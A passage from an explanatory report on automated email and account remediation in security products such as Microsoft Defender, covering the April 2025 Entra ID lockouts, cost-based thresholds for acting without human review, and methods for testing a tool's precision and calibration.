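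Defender can then disable the account in Entra ID, in Active Directory or in both, depending on where the organisation keeps it. It can also "contain" the user, which blocks the account on devices that Defender protects without disabling it in the sign-in service. Containment can stop an attacker from moving between office computers, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it to keep the attacker out of a cloud mailbox. Microsoft calls containment temporary, but its overview gives no time limit for a disabled account, so an organisation should assume that someone will have to re-enable it.

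Microsoft says that containment actions maintain a "confidence level of 99% or higher", based on data from real use. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so at most about one malicious verdict in 100 should be wrong. Microsoft calculated this figure for its own product and decides which verdicts count as correct, using machine learning, other Defender evidence and expert classification. It doesn't give the number of cases or a separate figure for disabled accounts, and precision doesn't measure how many attacks the feature misses. The testing method is more reassuring than the figure, because Microsoft runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. ERNW's independent tests measured how quickly services enforce a revocation, not whether Defender picks the right accounts.

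In a Microsoft customer story, Defender cut off a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after first detecting an attack. The software took 102 seconds to reach a decision and 26 to carry it out. Few security teams could approve an action that quickly, but this is one success that the vendor chose to publish, and it involved a device rather than an account. Defender can also release an isolated device automatically to limit the harm to the business if nobody intervenes.

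When Defender acts, the incident page shows a yellow banner and an "Attack Disruption" tag, and administrators can set up email notifications. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* gives log searches for finding disabled accounts. Microsoft says the security team can undo every automatic action. As with a deleted email, undoing the action restores access but does not recover the hours lost. The person who undoes it also needs a working account.

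Administrators can exclude particular accounts, internet addresses or groups of devices from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against doing so because exclusions weaken protection. To switch off the whole feature, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that exclusions do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections, the rules an organisation writes for itself.

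### The lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Entra ID had flagged users' credentials as leaked and locked the users out. BleepingComputer reported that the affected accounts had multifactor authentication and showed no suspicious sign-ins, and some administrators said the passwords were not used anywhere else.

Microsoft explained the cause in a customer notice quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). On Friday 18 April, it discovered that its internal logs contained short-lived refresh tokens for a small percentage of users, when they should have held only data about the tokens. It invalidated the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally triggered alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

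Invalidating the tokens should have required little more of users than signing in again. The false alerts did more damage. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes a Reddit post in which one administrator said that the alert alone had raised users' risk "from zero to high". Another administrator reported an error code for a block under a conditional access policy, a rule that an organisation sets to control who may sign in and how. At least some of the alerts therefore seem to have led to lockouts because of customers' own rules against high-risk accounts. A rule that asked for a new password would have given those users a way to regain access.

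Many administrators blamed the lockouts on a new Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation. In the log that Office 365 IT Pros examined, the application appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April and invalidated the writer's refresh tokens at 05:01. Microsoft's notice doesn't mention the application, but both explanations could be true if Microsoft used it to invalidate the tokens. The notice dates the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day later than the log. That date is probably wrong, because press reports also place the lockouts on Saturday 19 April.

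The scale is uncertain. On Reddit, someone at a company that manages other firms' computers said that about a third of its own accounts were locked. A security monitoring provider claimed to have received more than 20,000 notifications from customers. Nobody appears to have verified either figure in the press accounts, and a notification isn't necessarily a locked account. Johannes Ulrich mentioned the one-third figure on his security podcast, but he attributed it only to "some" reports, so it may well come from the same post. Office 365 IT Pros had just one affected account.

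Recovery was simple for people who knew what to do. The Office 365 IT Pros writer regained access by resetting his password. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* reported that administrators could also mark a user as safe in Entra ID. But the service health page that Office 365 IT Pros checked showed no Entra ID problem, and one customer said Microsoft had blamed a regional outage. An administrator who believed the alerts could have spent the Easter weekend investigating attacks that had not happened. BleepingComputer also reported that Microsoft had promised affected customers a review of the incident.

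Attack disruption requires several kinds of evidence, which should offer some protection against a single false alert like this one. But an average precision of 99% does little to predict what happens when a vendor error marks many healthy accounts as compromised at once.

### When a lockout is dangerous

A wrong suspension costs most office workers a morning's work, but a doctor on a night shift could lose access to test results or prescriptions if the hospital uses the same account for its clinical systems. That could harm a patient in ways that restoring the account an hour later might not reverse. A hospital can require approval before suspending clinicians on duty, provided someone can answer overnight and telephone the ward. It also needs another way into the clinical system, with a record of who used it, because an ordinary outage could also lock clinicians out.

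If a tool suspends a company's only administrator, nobody inside the company may be able to undo the suspension. Organisations guard against this with emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, which they use only when normal administration fails. It makes sense to have at least two, with sign-in methods that don't depend on the same person's phone, and to keep their security keys in a safe. An administrator should exclude these accounts from any sign-in rule that could lock out everyone else, and from attack disruption, which has its own exclusion list. Any use of them should raise an alert, and staff should test them regularly.

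An automated tool might suspend incident responders by mistake, because searching many mailboxes or connecting to one computer after another can resemble an attack. Suspending them during an incident would lock out the people able to correct the mistake, and an attacker might try to provoke a suspension. Responders therefore need separate accounts for investigation and a way to communicate that doesn't rely on the suspended account, such as a printed phone list.

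These reasons do not justify excluding every important user. An administrator's account is among the most useful to an attacker, and excluding it stops all of attack disruption's automatic actions against it, not only suspension. The exclusion list should be short. For each account on it, the organisation can require a passkey, use a separate rule to keep automatic session revocation where making the user sign in again would be safe, and name a person who will respond to alerts at any hour.

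## Calculating when acting alone costs less than waiting

A hospital that requires approval before suspending an on-duty clinician's account gives an attacker more time in it, while an office that lets its tool suspend a clerk's account immediately will sometimes make her lose a morning's work over a false alarm. Both have weighed the harm of acting late against the harm of acting wrongly, probably by instinct. Simple algebra makes the comparison explicit and shows which numbers matter most.

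The method comes from machine learning. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) considers how software should classify things when one kind of error costs more than another. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, meaning its average cost over many similar cases. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) had already described the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify a case, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) treat this "reject" option as a third decision that expresses doubt. Their example is a tumour diagnosis, where a mistake is serious and a reliable answer takes expertise. In email security, the expert is the analyst who reviews the tool's proposed actions. A phishing email can do harm while it waits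 for review, so the calculation must also include the cost of waiting.

### Three options and their costs

Let p be the probability that a message or account is malicious. Four costs then matter:

- F is the cost of acting against something harmless, including whatever loss remains after someone has undone the action.
- R is the cost of a review, which is mostly the analyst's time.
- W is the expected harm from a malicious item while it waits for review.
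- L is the expected harm from a malicious item if nobody ever acts on it.

| Option | Cost if harmless | Cost if malicious | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | F | 0 | (1 − p)F |
| Review first | R | R + W | R + pW |
| Leave alone | 0 | L | pL |

Acting at once is cheaper than reviewing first when (1 − p)F is less than R + pW. Moving the terms with p to one side gives F − R < p(F + W), so the tool should act alone when

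p > (F − R) / (F + W).

Reviewing first is cheaper than leaving the item alone when R + pW is less than pL, which means

p > R / (L − W).

The first threshold rises as wrong actions cost more and falls as reviews or delays cost more. The second depends on L − W, the harm that a review can still prevent.

Multiplying every cost by the same number does not change the best decision, according to teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a group at the University of Munich. An organisation therefore only needs to know how large the costs are relative to one another, and it can measure them in minutes of lost work if it would rather not put a price on everything.

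The formulas assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, that acting prevents all the remaining harm, and that a harmless message stays in the inbox during the review, so its recipient loses nothing. They also assume that L is larger than W, that F is larger than R, and that p is the true probability of malice, which may differ from the tool's stated confidence. W and L count only harm after the verdict, because no option can prevent earlier harm.

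Elkan also warns against cost tables that make no economic sense. An easy mistake here is to charge the tool $200 for every attack it misses and also credit it with $200 for every attack it stops. This counts the same loss twice and makes automatic action look better than it is.

### Four worked examples

All the dollar values in these examples are invented. Suppose that wrongly quarantining a message costs $20 on average and a review costs $10. A malicious message is expected to cause $50 of harm while it waits for review, or $200 if nobody removes it. The first formula gives 10/70, or 14.3%, and the second gives 10/150, or 6.7%. The organisation should leave a message alone if its probability of being malicious is below 6.7%, review it between 6.7% and 14.3%, and let the tool quarantine it above 14.3%.

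At a threshold of 14.3%, acting alone costs the same as waiting for review, even though six out of seven messages with exactly that probability are harmless. Six wrongful quarantines cost $120 in total, while reviewing all seven messages would cost $70 plus $50 of harm from the malicious one, which is also $120. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that classifiers usually use a threshold of 0.5 and that this is most likely not the best choice. A threshold of 0.5 suits a tool only if its two kinds of error cost the same.

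The next table keeps R at $10 and changes the action.

| Action (invented values) | F | W | Act alone when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a message | $20 | $50 | 14.3% |
| Permanently delete a message | $2,000 | $50 | 97.1% |
| Suspend an office worker's account | $500 | $2,500 | 16.3% |
| Suspend an on-duty clinician's account | $20,000 | $2,500 | 88.8% |

In this calculation, permanently deleting a message prevents no more harm than quarantining it, but does a hundred times as much harm when the verdict is wrong. Deletion therefore needs far stronger evidence, even when the message and the attacker are the same. If a tool can quarantine a message, there is no reason to let it permanently delete the message without human review, however high its confidence.

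The two suspensions differ only in whose account is suspended. A single threshold for every user would be too high for the office worker or too low for the clinician. Microsoft reports at least 99% precision for its containment actions, which would clear both thresholds, but that figure is an average over many customers. Clinicians who sign in at odd hours from shared computers may trigger more false positives than the average user.

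An organisation may still refuse to suspend office workers at 16.3%, because roughly five in six of the people at that level would have done nothing wrong. If staff resent such suspensions or start working around the security team, F should include that cost. If each wrongful suspension costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 44.2%.

Reviewing first can cost more than it saves, even in doubtful cases. With the quarantine values, it is never the cheapest option once a review costs more than $13.64, which is just under 14 minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. Above that cost, the choice is between acting and leaving the email alone, and acting is cheaper when p exceeds F/(F + L), which is 9.1% here.

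### If the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers sometimes release attacks and approve the removal of genuine mail. Let m be the share of malicious items that the reviewer passes as harmless, and e the share of harmless items that the reviewer condemns. The expected cost of reviewing first becomes

R + pW + pm(L − W) + (1 − p)eF.

The two new terms are the harm from attacks that the reviewer lets through and the cost of wrong actions that the reviewer approves. Acting alone is now cheaper than reviewing when

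p > ((1 − e)F − R) / ((1 − e)F + W + m(L − W)).

Suppose, again using invented rates, that the reviewer misses 20% of attacks and mistakes 10% of harmless messages for attacks. The threshold for automatic quarantine falls from 14.3% to 8.2%, while a review is cheaper than leaving a message alone only above 9.8%. Reviewing first is therefore never the cheapest option. The organisation would do better to let the tool quarantine everything above 9.1% and leave the rest alone.

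Prior approval can't make an irreversible action such as permanent deletion safe if the reviewer is often wrong. With the same reviewer as before, the threshold for acting alone falls only slightly, from 97.1% to 95.2%, but the threshold for sending a message for review rises to 65.6%, compared with 6.7% for a perfect reviewer. It rises because this reviewer would wrongly approve deleting one in ten harmless messages, at $2,000 per mistake. Below 65.6%, leaving the message in the mailbox costs less than sending it for review.

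### Holding first and reviewing later

The calculation so far assumes that the message stays in the mailbox during review. A tool can instead quarantine it at once and ask an analyst to check it soon afterwards. If the message is harmless, the analyst releases it after a short delay. Let h be the cost of that delay. The expected cost is then R + (1 − p)h, with no term for attack damage, because a malicious message can do no harm while it is quarantined.

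Holding first is cheaper than reviewing first when p exceeds h/(h + W), and cheaper than an unreviewed quarantine when p is below 1 − R/(F − h). If a short wrongful hold costs $5 and the other values are those of the quarantine example, holding first is cheaper than both when p is between 9.1% and 33.3%. The table shows the expected cost of each option at four probabilities.

| p | Leave alone | Review first | Hold, then review | Quarantine without review | Cheapest |
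|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $14.75 | $19.00 | Leave alone |
| 8% | $16.00 | $14.00 | $14.60 | $18.40 | Review first |
| 25% | $50.00 | $22.50 | $13.75 | $15.00 | Hold, then review |
| 95% | $190.00 | $57.50 | $10.25 | $1.00 | Quarantine without review |

Reviewing first now costs the least only between 6.7% and 9.1%, and unreviewed quarantine does so only from 33.3%, up from 14.3%. Holding first costs the least between those two ranges, which removes most of the case for prior approval and part of the case for full autonomy.

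Holding first may often be the cheapest option for messages that employees report. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) covers 15 months from July 2019 at a large company, where employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the researchers' own phishing exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% or so were something worse. At that rate, with the invented costs, prior approval would cost $19.00 a message, unreviewed quarantine $16.40, and holding first $14.10.

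Holding a message first splits the decision between the tool and a person. The tool decides alone that nobody should open the message for the next half hour, and a person decides what happens to it after that. People who distrust the tool's verdicts could accept this arrangement because each mistake costs $5, and people worried about slow approvals could accept it because the attacker gains nothing while the message waits for review.

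In the paper supplier example, AIR proposed removing a cluster of 21 messages, of which 15 were malicious and six were real payment reminders. With the same invented costs, leaving all 21 in place would cost $3,000. If one $10 review covered the whole cluster, prior approval would cost $760, because recipients could still open the 15 malicious messages during the wait. Quarantining all 21 without review would cost $120. Holding all 21 and then releasing the six reminders would cost $40, and would still be the cheapest option if the review took five times as long. These totals count each wrong removal separately, although losing six reminders from one supplier could do more damage than the sum of the individual losses.

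Holding a message first saves money only if someone reviews it promptly, so an organisation that checks its quarantine once a week won't get the benefit. If a wrongful hold costs $5 for half an hour and the cost grows steadily, it reaches $10 after an hour. By then a review costs as much as it could save, and the organisation might as well leave the message in quarantine until somebody complains.

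Some actions have no harmless temporary version. Quarantining an email doesn't stop a payment that the clerk has already made. For accounts, the closest option is to revoke the user's sessions at once and let a person decide on suspension, but an attacker with the password may get back in. Suppose that forcing the clinician to sign in again costs $50 if the alert is false, and that an attacker still does $500 of the original $2,500 of harm during the review if it is true. Revoking sessions first then costs less on average than waiting for approval if the probability that the alert is true is above 2.4%, and less than immediate suspension if it is below 97.5%. The range is this wide, even though revoking sessions may not keep the attacker out, because a wrongful suspension costs far more than a wrongful sign-in prompt.

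### How quickly the harm happens

The size of W depends on how much an attacker can achieve before the reviewer decides. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools data from many organisations, found that the median time from opening a phishing email to clicking its link was 21 seconds. Entering data on the fake page took another 28 seconds. Verizon gives these times alongside results from phishing exercises, so they probably describe simulated attacks.

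No approval queue can work that fast, but a slower removal can still protect some recipients. Verizon's figures count from when someone opens the email, and forty recipients won't all open it at the same moment. Some will be in meetings or asleep. A removal ten minutes after delivery is too late for the first reader but early enough for someone who gets back from lunch an hour later. The useful number would be the time from delivery to click, which Verizon's figures don't include.

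Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, gives a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 simulated email campaigns, but its chapter on social engineering has no new figure for how soon people click. If 1.4% of recipients click and all the harm comes from clicks, the invented L of $200 implies a loss of about $14,300 per click. Many clicks cost nothing, because the reader stops at the sign-in page or multifactor authentication blocks the attacker, so the average loss from the remaining clicks would have to be far higher.

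Tools that wait for an employee's report also lose the time before the first report arrives. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of the reports they received arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people, 8 to 25 of them would report it, with one report very likely in the first five minutes. That last estimate is optimistic if only eight people report. If each has a 10% chance of doing so within five minutes, the chance of at least one early report is only about 57%, compared with about 93% for 25 people.

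The forty recipients of the supplier's email would also produce eight reports at the 20% reporting rate that Verizon found in exercises during 2023. If they act independently and follow the timing that Lain and colleagues found, the chance of at least one report within half an hour is about 94%. A tool that starts from reports will therefore probably begin before many recipients have opened the email, but after the fastest readers have clicked. An organisation that automates only message removal does not help those readers, who are the most likely to be harmed and need action on their accounts.

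The evidence on what happens after a compromise is more scattered. Verizon's 2024 report examined two days of listings on one criminal market for passwords and browser cookies stolen by malware, and found that 65% of the credentials were on sale within a day of being stolen. The 2026 report found that, among ransomware victims with a known credential leak in the preceding year, half had one within the 95 days before the attack became public. Some of these leaks may have been unrelated to the attack, since even small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year.

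Criminals also resell access. In the offers Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. When a thief sells a password, the victim may have days or weeks before the worst damage, but an attacker who wants to redirect an invoice may start within minutes of getting into the mailbox. The median fraudulent transaction in business email compromise was around $50,000, according to FBI data in Verizon's 2024 report. These sources don't support a single value of W for all compromised accounts. W should be higher for an account that can approve payments than for one that can only read a staff newsletter.

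An organisation can estimate W for messages more accurately from its own logs. For each past attack, it can compare the times of the verdict, the clicks (excluding those made by security scanners) and the analyst's decision. If 100 clicks came after the verdict and 30 of those came before the decision, W is roughly 30% of L. With the quarantine values, once W exceeds $90, or 45% of L, reviewing first is not the cheapest option at any probability.

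The answer can therefore change with the time of day. A team may clear its queue in ten minutes during office hours but take until morning to review overnight alerts, so it needs a separate value of W for each period. If overnight waits raise W to $150, requiring approval before quarantine is no longer worth its cost at night, though it may be during the day.

### Testing a range of costs

F is usually the hardest number to estimate. A recipient who never sees a genuine email can't complain about it, and the cost may fall on the supplier who sent it. Losses also vary enormously. If 999 wrongful quarantines in 1,000 cost nothing and one loses a $20,000 contract, the average loss is $20. A security team that checked 300 such mistakes would have about a 74% chance of finding no loss, and might conclude that F was zero.

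*How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001), a reply to a question in a data-mining newsletter, summarises work with B. Zadrozny on cases where the costs and probabilities are both unknown. The cost of an error varies from case to case, so software has to estimate it for each one, just as it estimates the probability. For email, a missing message from a court and a missing newsletter shouldn't have the same F.

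L is uncertain too, despite the many published figures for the cost of a breach. Verizon (2026) reports that insurable losses in cyber claims rose from roughly $60,000 to around $100,000 between 2019 and 2024. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* covers IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations, which found an average about sixty times Verizon's latest figure. The two measure different things, since insurance covers only some losses and IBM studied organisations that had lost thousands of records. Neither figure can be used as L for one phishing email, because most phishing emails don't cause a breach.

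L is each of these figures multiplied by the chance that one malicious email leads to such a loss. If 1.4% of recipients click and one click in ten leads to a breach, which is a guess, L is $140 with the insurance figure and $8,400 with IBM's. If a quarter of the harm happens during the wait, W is $35 or $2,100. The table gives the threshold for acting without review under both values, with R still at $10.

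| Cost of a wrong action (F) | Threshold if W = $35 | Threshold if W = $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 18.2% | 0.5% |
| $200 | 80.9% | 8.3% |
| $2,000 | 97.8% | 48.5% |

The thresholds vary widely, but many decisions don't require exact cost estimates. If the true probability is 90%, acting at once is cheaper than reviewing first in five of the six cases. The exception is the case where a mistake is very expensive and delay costs little. An organisation that may be in that position should focus on estimating those two costs. The 0.5% threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because at that level the tool would remove almost 200 genuine messages for every attack. Staff would stop relying on their email, and F would rise above $20.

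It can be easier to turn the question round and ask how expensive a mistake would have to be to change the decision. Rearranging the first formula gives a break-even cost of

F = (R + pW) / (1 − p).

With R at $10, W at $50 and p at 95%, this is $1,150. A company can judge whether the average wrongful quarantine costs more than that without knowing F exactly. Holding first is already cheaper than unreviewed quarantine once F exceeds h + R/(1 − p), or $205 with the same figures. A company might decide that F is below $205 for ordinary mail and above it for mail from courts and major customers. The tool could then quarantine suspicious ordinary mail without review and hold the rest for an analyst to check within half an hour.

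The break-even cost rises steeply when p is high, from $1,150 at 95% to $5,950 at 99%. A tool that reports 99% when the true probability is 95% would therefore accept a mistake about five times as costly as it should. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of item. The difference between 95% and 99% doesn't affect the decision to quarantine, which has a threshold of 14.3%, but it determines whether the tool should delete permanently, because the threshold for that is 97.1%.

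## Testing whether the tool's verdicts are accurate enough

The cost thresholds apply to the true probability that a message is malicious, which an organisation can learn only by checking the tool's verdicts. Product tests usually report the share of attacks a tool catches and the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). Both figures can look excellent even when most of the messages the tool removes are harmless.

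### Why a low false-positive rate isn't enough

Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 500 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.5%. A tool catches 98% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Its precision, the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct, is about 83%. If the same tool checks 100,000 messages that another filter has already delivered, perhaps only 20 are malicious, and precision falls to about 16%.

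| | Incoming mail | Delivered mail |
|---|---|---|
| Messages examined | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious messages | 500 | 20 |
| Malicious messages caught (98%) | 490 | 19.6 |
| Harmless messages flagged (0.1%) | 99.5 | 100 |
| Precision | 83% | 16% |

Precision is lower on delivered mail because there are far fewer attacks to find, not because the tool has become worse at recognising them. It wrongly flags about 100 messages in both cases, because nearly all the mail is harmless. Catching all 20 attacks would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 95%, the tool would have to cut its false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

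*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

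Axelsson then imagined a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. These numbers were assumptions, and Axelsson called for later work to measure them. He also expected that a security officer who got so many false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. An automated remediation tool removes the message whether or not anyone pays attention to the alarm.

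A good filter sharply lowers the base rate for any tool that runs after it. In Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), an independent test of add-ons for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's basic filter let through four of 9,725 phishing messages in August 2026. The testers warn that this result depends on their configuration and mix of samples, so other organisations shouldn't expect the same rate.

Messages that employees report have a much higher base rate of threats. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 18% of them were worse than spam. At that rate, the example tool would have a precision of 99.5% if it still wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would probably wrongly flag more, because the features that made an employee suspicious may also mislead the tool. If it wrongly flagged 5%, precision would be 81%. An organisation therefore needs separate accuracy results for incoming,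 delivered and reported mail.

### Checking the tool's stated confidence

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers take a set of "malicious" verdicts that people have checked and group them by stated confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts checked | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
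|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.79 | 200 | 66% | 118 | 59% |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 300 | 88% | 246 | 82% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 400 | 97% | 364 | 91% |
| 0.99 and above | 600 | 99.5% | 570 | 95% |

This tool is overconfident in every group. In the top group, its confidence scores imply one wrong verdict in 200, but one in 20 is wrong. Chance could almost explain the gap in the lowest group, which has only 200 verdicts, but not the gap in the top group, where the true share of correct verdicts is probably between 93% and 97%.

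Researchers often reduce such a table to the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the size of each group, which is 5.5 percentage points here. That average can hide a serious problem in the top group, where a tool is most likely to act alone, so testers should keep the whole table. If the gaps are stable, the organisation can replace the tool's own numbers with the measured shares and treat a stated 99.5% as 95%.

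A well-calibrated tool isn't necessarily useful. If a tool gave every incoming message in the first example a 0.5% probability of being malicious, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish malicious messages from legitimate ones. Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. If the example tool reported 83% confidence in each malicious verdict, that figure would be accurate for incoming mail but far too high for delivered mail.

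If a product uses confidence bands in place of probabilities, as Defender does, an organisation can still measure the precision of each band.

### When a language model gives the confidence

A language model can also give a confidence score with its verdict, such as 95% for an email it labels as phishing. The model may generate that number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process ensures that 95 out of 100 such verdicts are right.

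Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, propose evaluating LLM phishing detectors on calibration, consistency and robustness as well as accuracy. They found that reliability varied independently of accuracy. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most accurate model's confidence is also the most trustworthy. The paper's examples of accurate models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B, are old by 2026 standards, so it is better evidence that a current model should be tested than of how that model will perform.

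*JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compares language models with Jev 1.13, which its developer, TypeSafe AI, says returns probabilities in a fixed format instead of prose. The paper argues for measuring whether a model's reported confidence is informative, although it acknowledges that the calibration research it cites isn't specific to phishing. Testers can log and group fixed-format probabilities more easily than prose, but they still have to compare them with the correct verdicts.

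Testers can also submit the same email several times, and then again with harmless changes to the wording. If the model's confidence is 0.97 on one run and 0.70 on the next, whether the message passes an approval threshold of 0.95 depends partly on chance.

### Running the tool without letting it act

The test begins with the tool switched on but unable to act, which some products call audit or report-only mode. AIR's default setting in Defender is similar because it waits for approval before acting. During the trial, the organisation logs each verdict with its time, stated confidence, proposed action and cluster. It should also keep copies of the messages, since ZAP may remove some before anyone checks them.

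Testers then draw one random sample from the messages the tool would have removed and another from those it would have left alone. They can estimate precision from the first sample. They need the second to find missed attacks, but these are so rare that a simple random sample will seldom contain one. In the delivered-mail example, the tool misses 0.4 attacks per 100,000 messages, so a tester who read 3,000 untouched messages would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

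Testers can find more missed attacks by checking a larger share of the mail where attacks are likely, such as messages just below the tool's threshold or messages that another product flagged. They must then correct for the uneven sampling. If they check one in ten of these messages and one in 1,000 of the rest, each attack found in the first group counts as ten, and each one found in the second counts as 1,000.

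The reviewers who label the messages shouldn't see the tool's verdict, because it may influence theirs. Testers can mix removed and untouched messages in one list, hide any scores or warning banners, and have two reviewers label each message separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Reviewers also need time and context. They may not be able to tell the paper supplier's real reminder from the attacker's copy until they call the accounts department, and a link that opened a blank page on delivery may lead to a fake sign-in page by the afternoon. If reviewers still can't decide after a few days, testers should report the message as uncertain and calculate precision with and without it.

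The vendor's opinion is a poor substitute for these labels. Customers can send disputed messages to Microsoft for review, but Microsoft (2026) says that since November 2025 it has used an AI grading system that relies less on manual review. A customer who tests Defender against the results of these reviews could be checking one Microsoft system against another.

Counting user complaints takes less work than labelling a sample, but it undercounts errors because people seldom notice when a message they weren't expecting is removed. Once the tool is acting on its own, an organisation can measure the undercount by comparing complaints with a labelled sample of removals. For example, if the sample implies 40 wrong removals in a month with two complaints, users reported one error in 20.

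### How many removals to check

If a share q of all removals is wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Removals checked, with no error | 95% upper bound on wrong removals |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 3,000 independently checked removals include no errors, the upper bound on the share of removals that are wrong is close to 0.1%. If the true share were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. One error in 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

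This 0.1% is a share of removed messages, whereas the 0.1% false-positive rate in the first example is a share of harmless messages. The tool in that example wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless mail, but 84% of the delivered messages it removed were harmless. Anyone reading a vendor's error rate needs to know which share it measures.

The formula also assumes that each check is independent, which isn't true of messages from the same cluster. If AIR removes 40 copies of one email, all 40 verdicts are likely to be right or wrong together. A sample of 3,000 removals from 75 such clusters might provide little more evidence than 75 separate checks, for which the upper bound is 3.9%. Testers can avoid this by sampling one message from each cluster. They should also report the number of messages in each misjudged cluster, since one mistake could affect anywhere from four people to 4,000.

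Collecting 3,000 removals can take a long time. In the delivered-mail example, a very precise tool would remove only about 20 of every 100,000 messages, so it would have to examine 15 million messages to remove 3,000. An organisation that receives 50,000 messages a day would need 300 days. It could instead check 300 removals in 30 days, accept an upper bound of 1%, and let the tool quarantine messages but not delete them permanently.

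Even a large sample may include too few rare but important messages to show how accurately the tool handles them. If only 30 of the 3,000 removed messages came from courts or hospitals, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be 9.5%, compared with 0.1% overall. Testers should list these categories before the trial, check every proposed removal in them, and report each category separately. If a category has too few cases, the organisation can keep requiring approval before the tool removes that mail.

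### What independent tests have found

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports one of the largest public tests, in which Virus Bulletin sent 99,011 real emails to eleven products over 16 days in May. The emails included 97,781 spam messages, 11,004 of which had a link to a phishing or malware site, and 1,177 legitimate messages. One product was a basic open-source filter and the other ten were full commercial-style security products. Nine of those ten made no errors on the legitimate messages.

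In the same month, Virus Bulletin ran its first test of add-ons that check mail after Microsoft 365's basic filter. It found no false positives from either product, Elpha Secure or Coro Email Security, but tested them on only 371 legitimate messages. Microsoft's filter had already put five other legitimate messages in the junk folder. The table's upper bounds are calculated from the published counts.

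| Product and test, May 2026 | Legitimate messages | False positives | 95% upper bound on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine full products in VBSpam | 1,177 each | 0 | 0.25% |
| Rspamd Premium in VBSpam | 1,177 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Rspamd, open source, in VBSpam | 1,177 | 39 | 4.3% |
| Both Microsoft 365 add-ons | 371 each | 0 | 0.8% |
| Microsoft 365's basic filter | 376 | 5 | 2.8% |

A perfect score in VBSpam therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.25%. At that rate, a tool that caught 98% of attacks in the delivered-mail example would have a precision of only 7%. The nine products may do far better, but a test with 1,177 legitimate messages is too small to show it.

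Precision also looks much better in VBSpam than it would in an office, because 99% of the test messages were spam. The open-source version of Rspamd caught 68% of the spam and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the legitimate mail, and more than 99.9% of its spam verdicts were correct. If 0.5% of the messages had been spam, with the same two rates, only about 9% of those verdicts would have been correct.

Răileanu and Luca rank products by subtracting five times a weighted false-positive rate from the spam catch rate, but stress that customers have different priorities. A buyer who wants a tool to remove delivered mail should look at the separate error counts rather than the combined score. Virus Bulletin's VBSpam test measures whether products classify messages correctly, not whether they choose the right cluster of messages to remove or the right account to suspend. Half of the solutions took part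 privately, with no published results, so the public scores may be better than the average.

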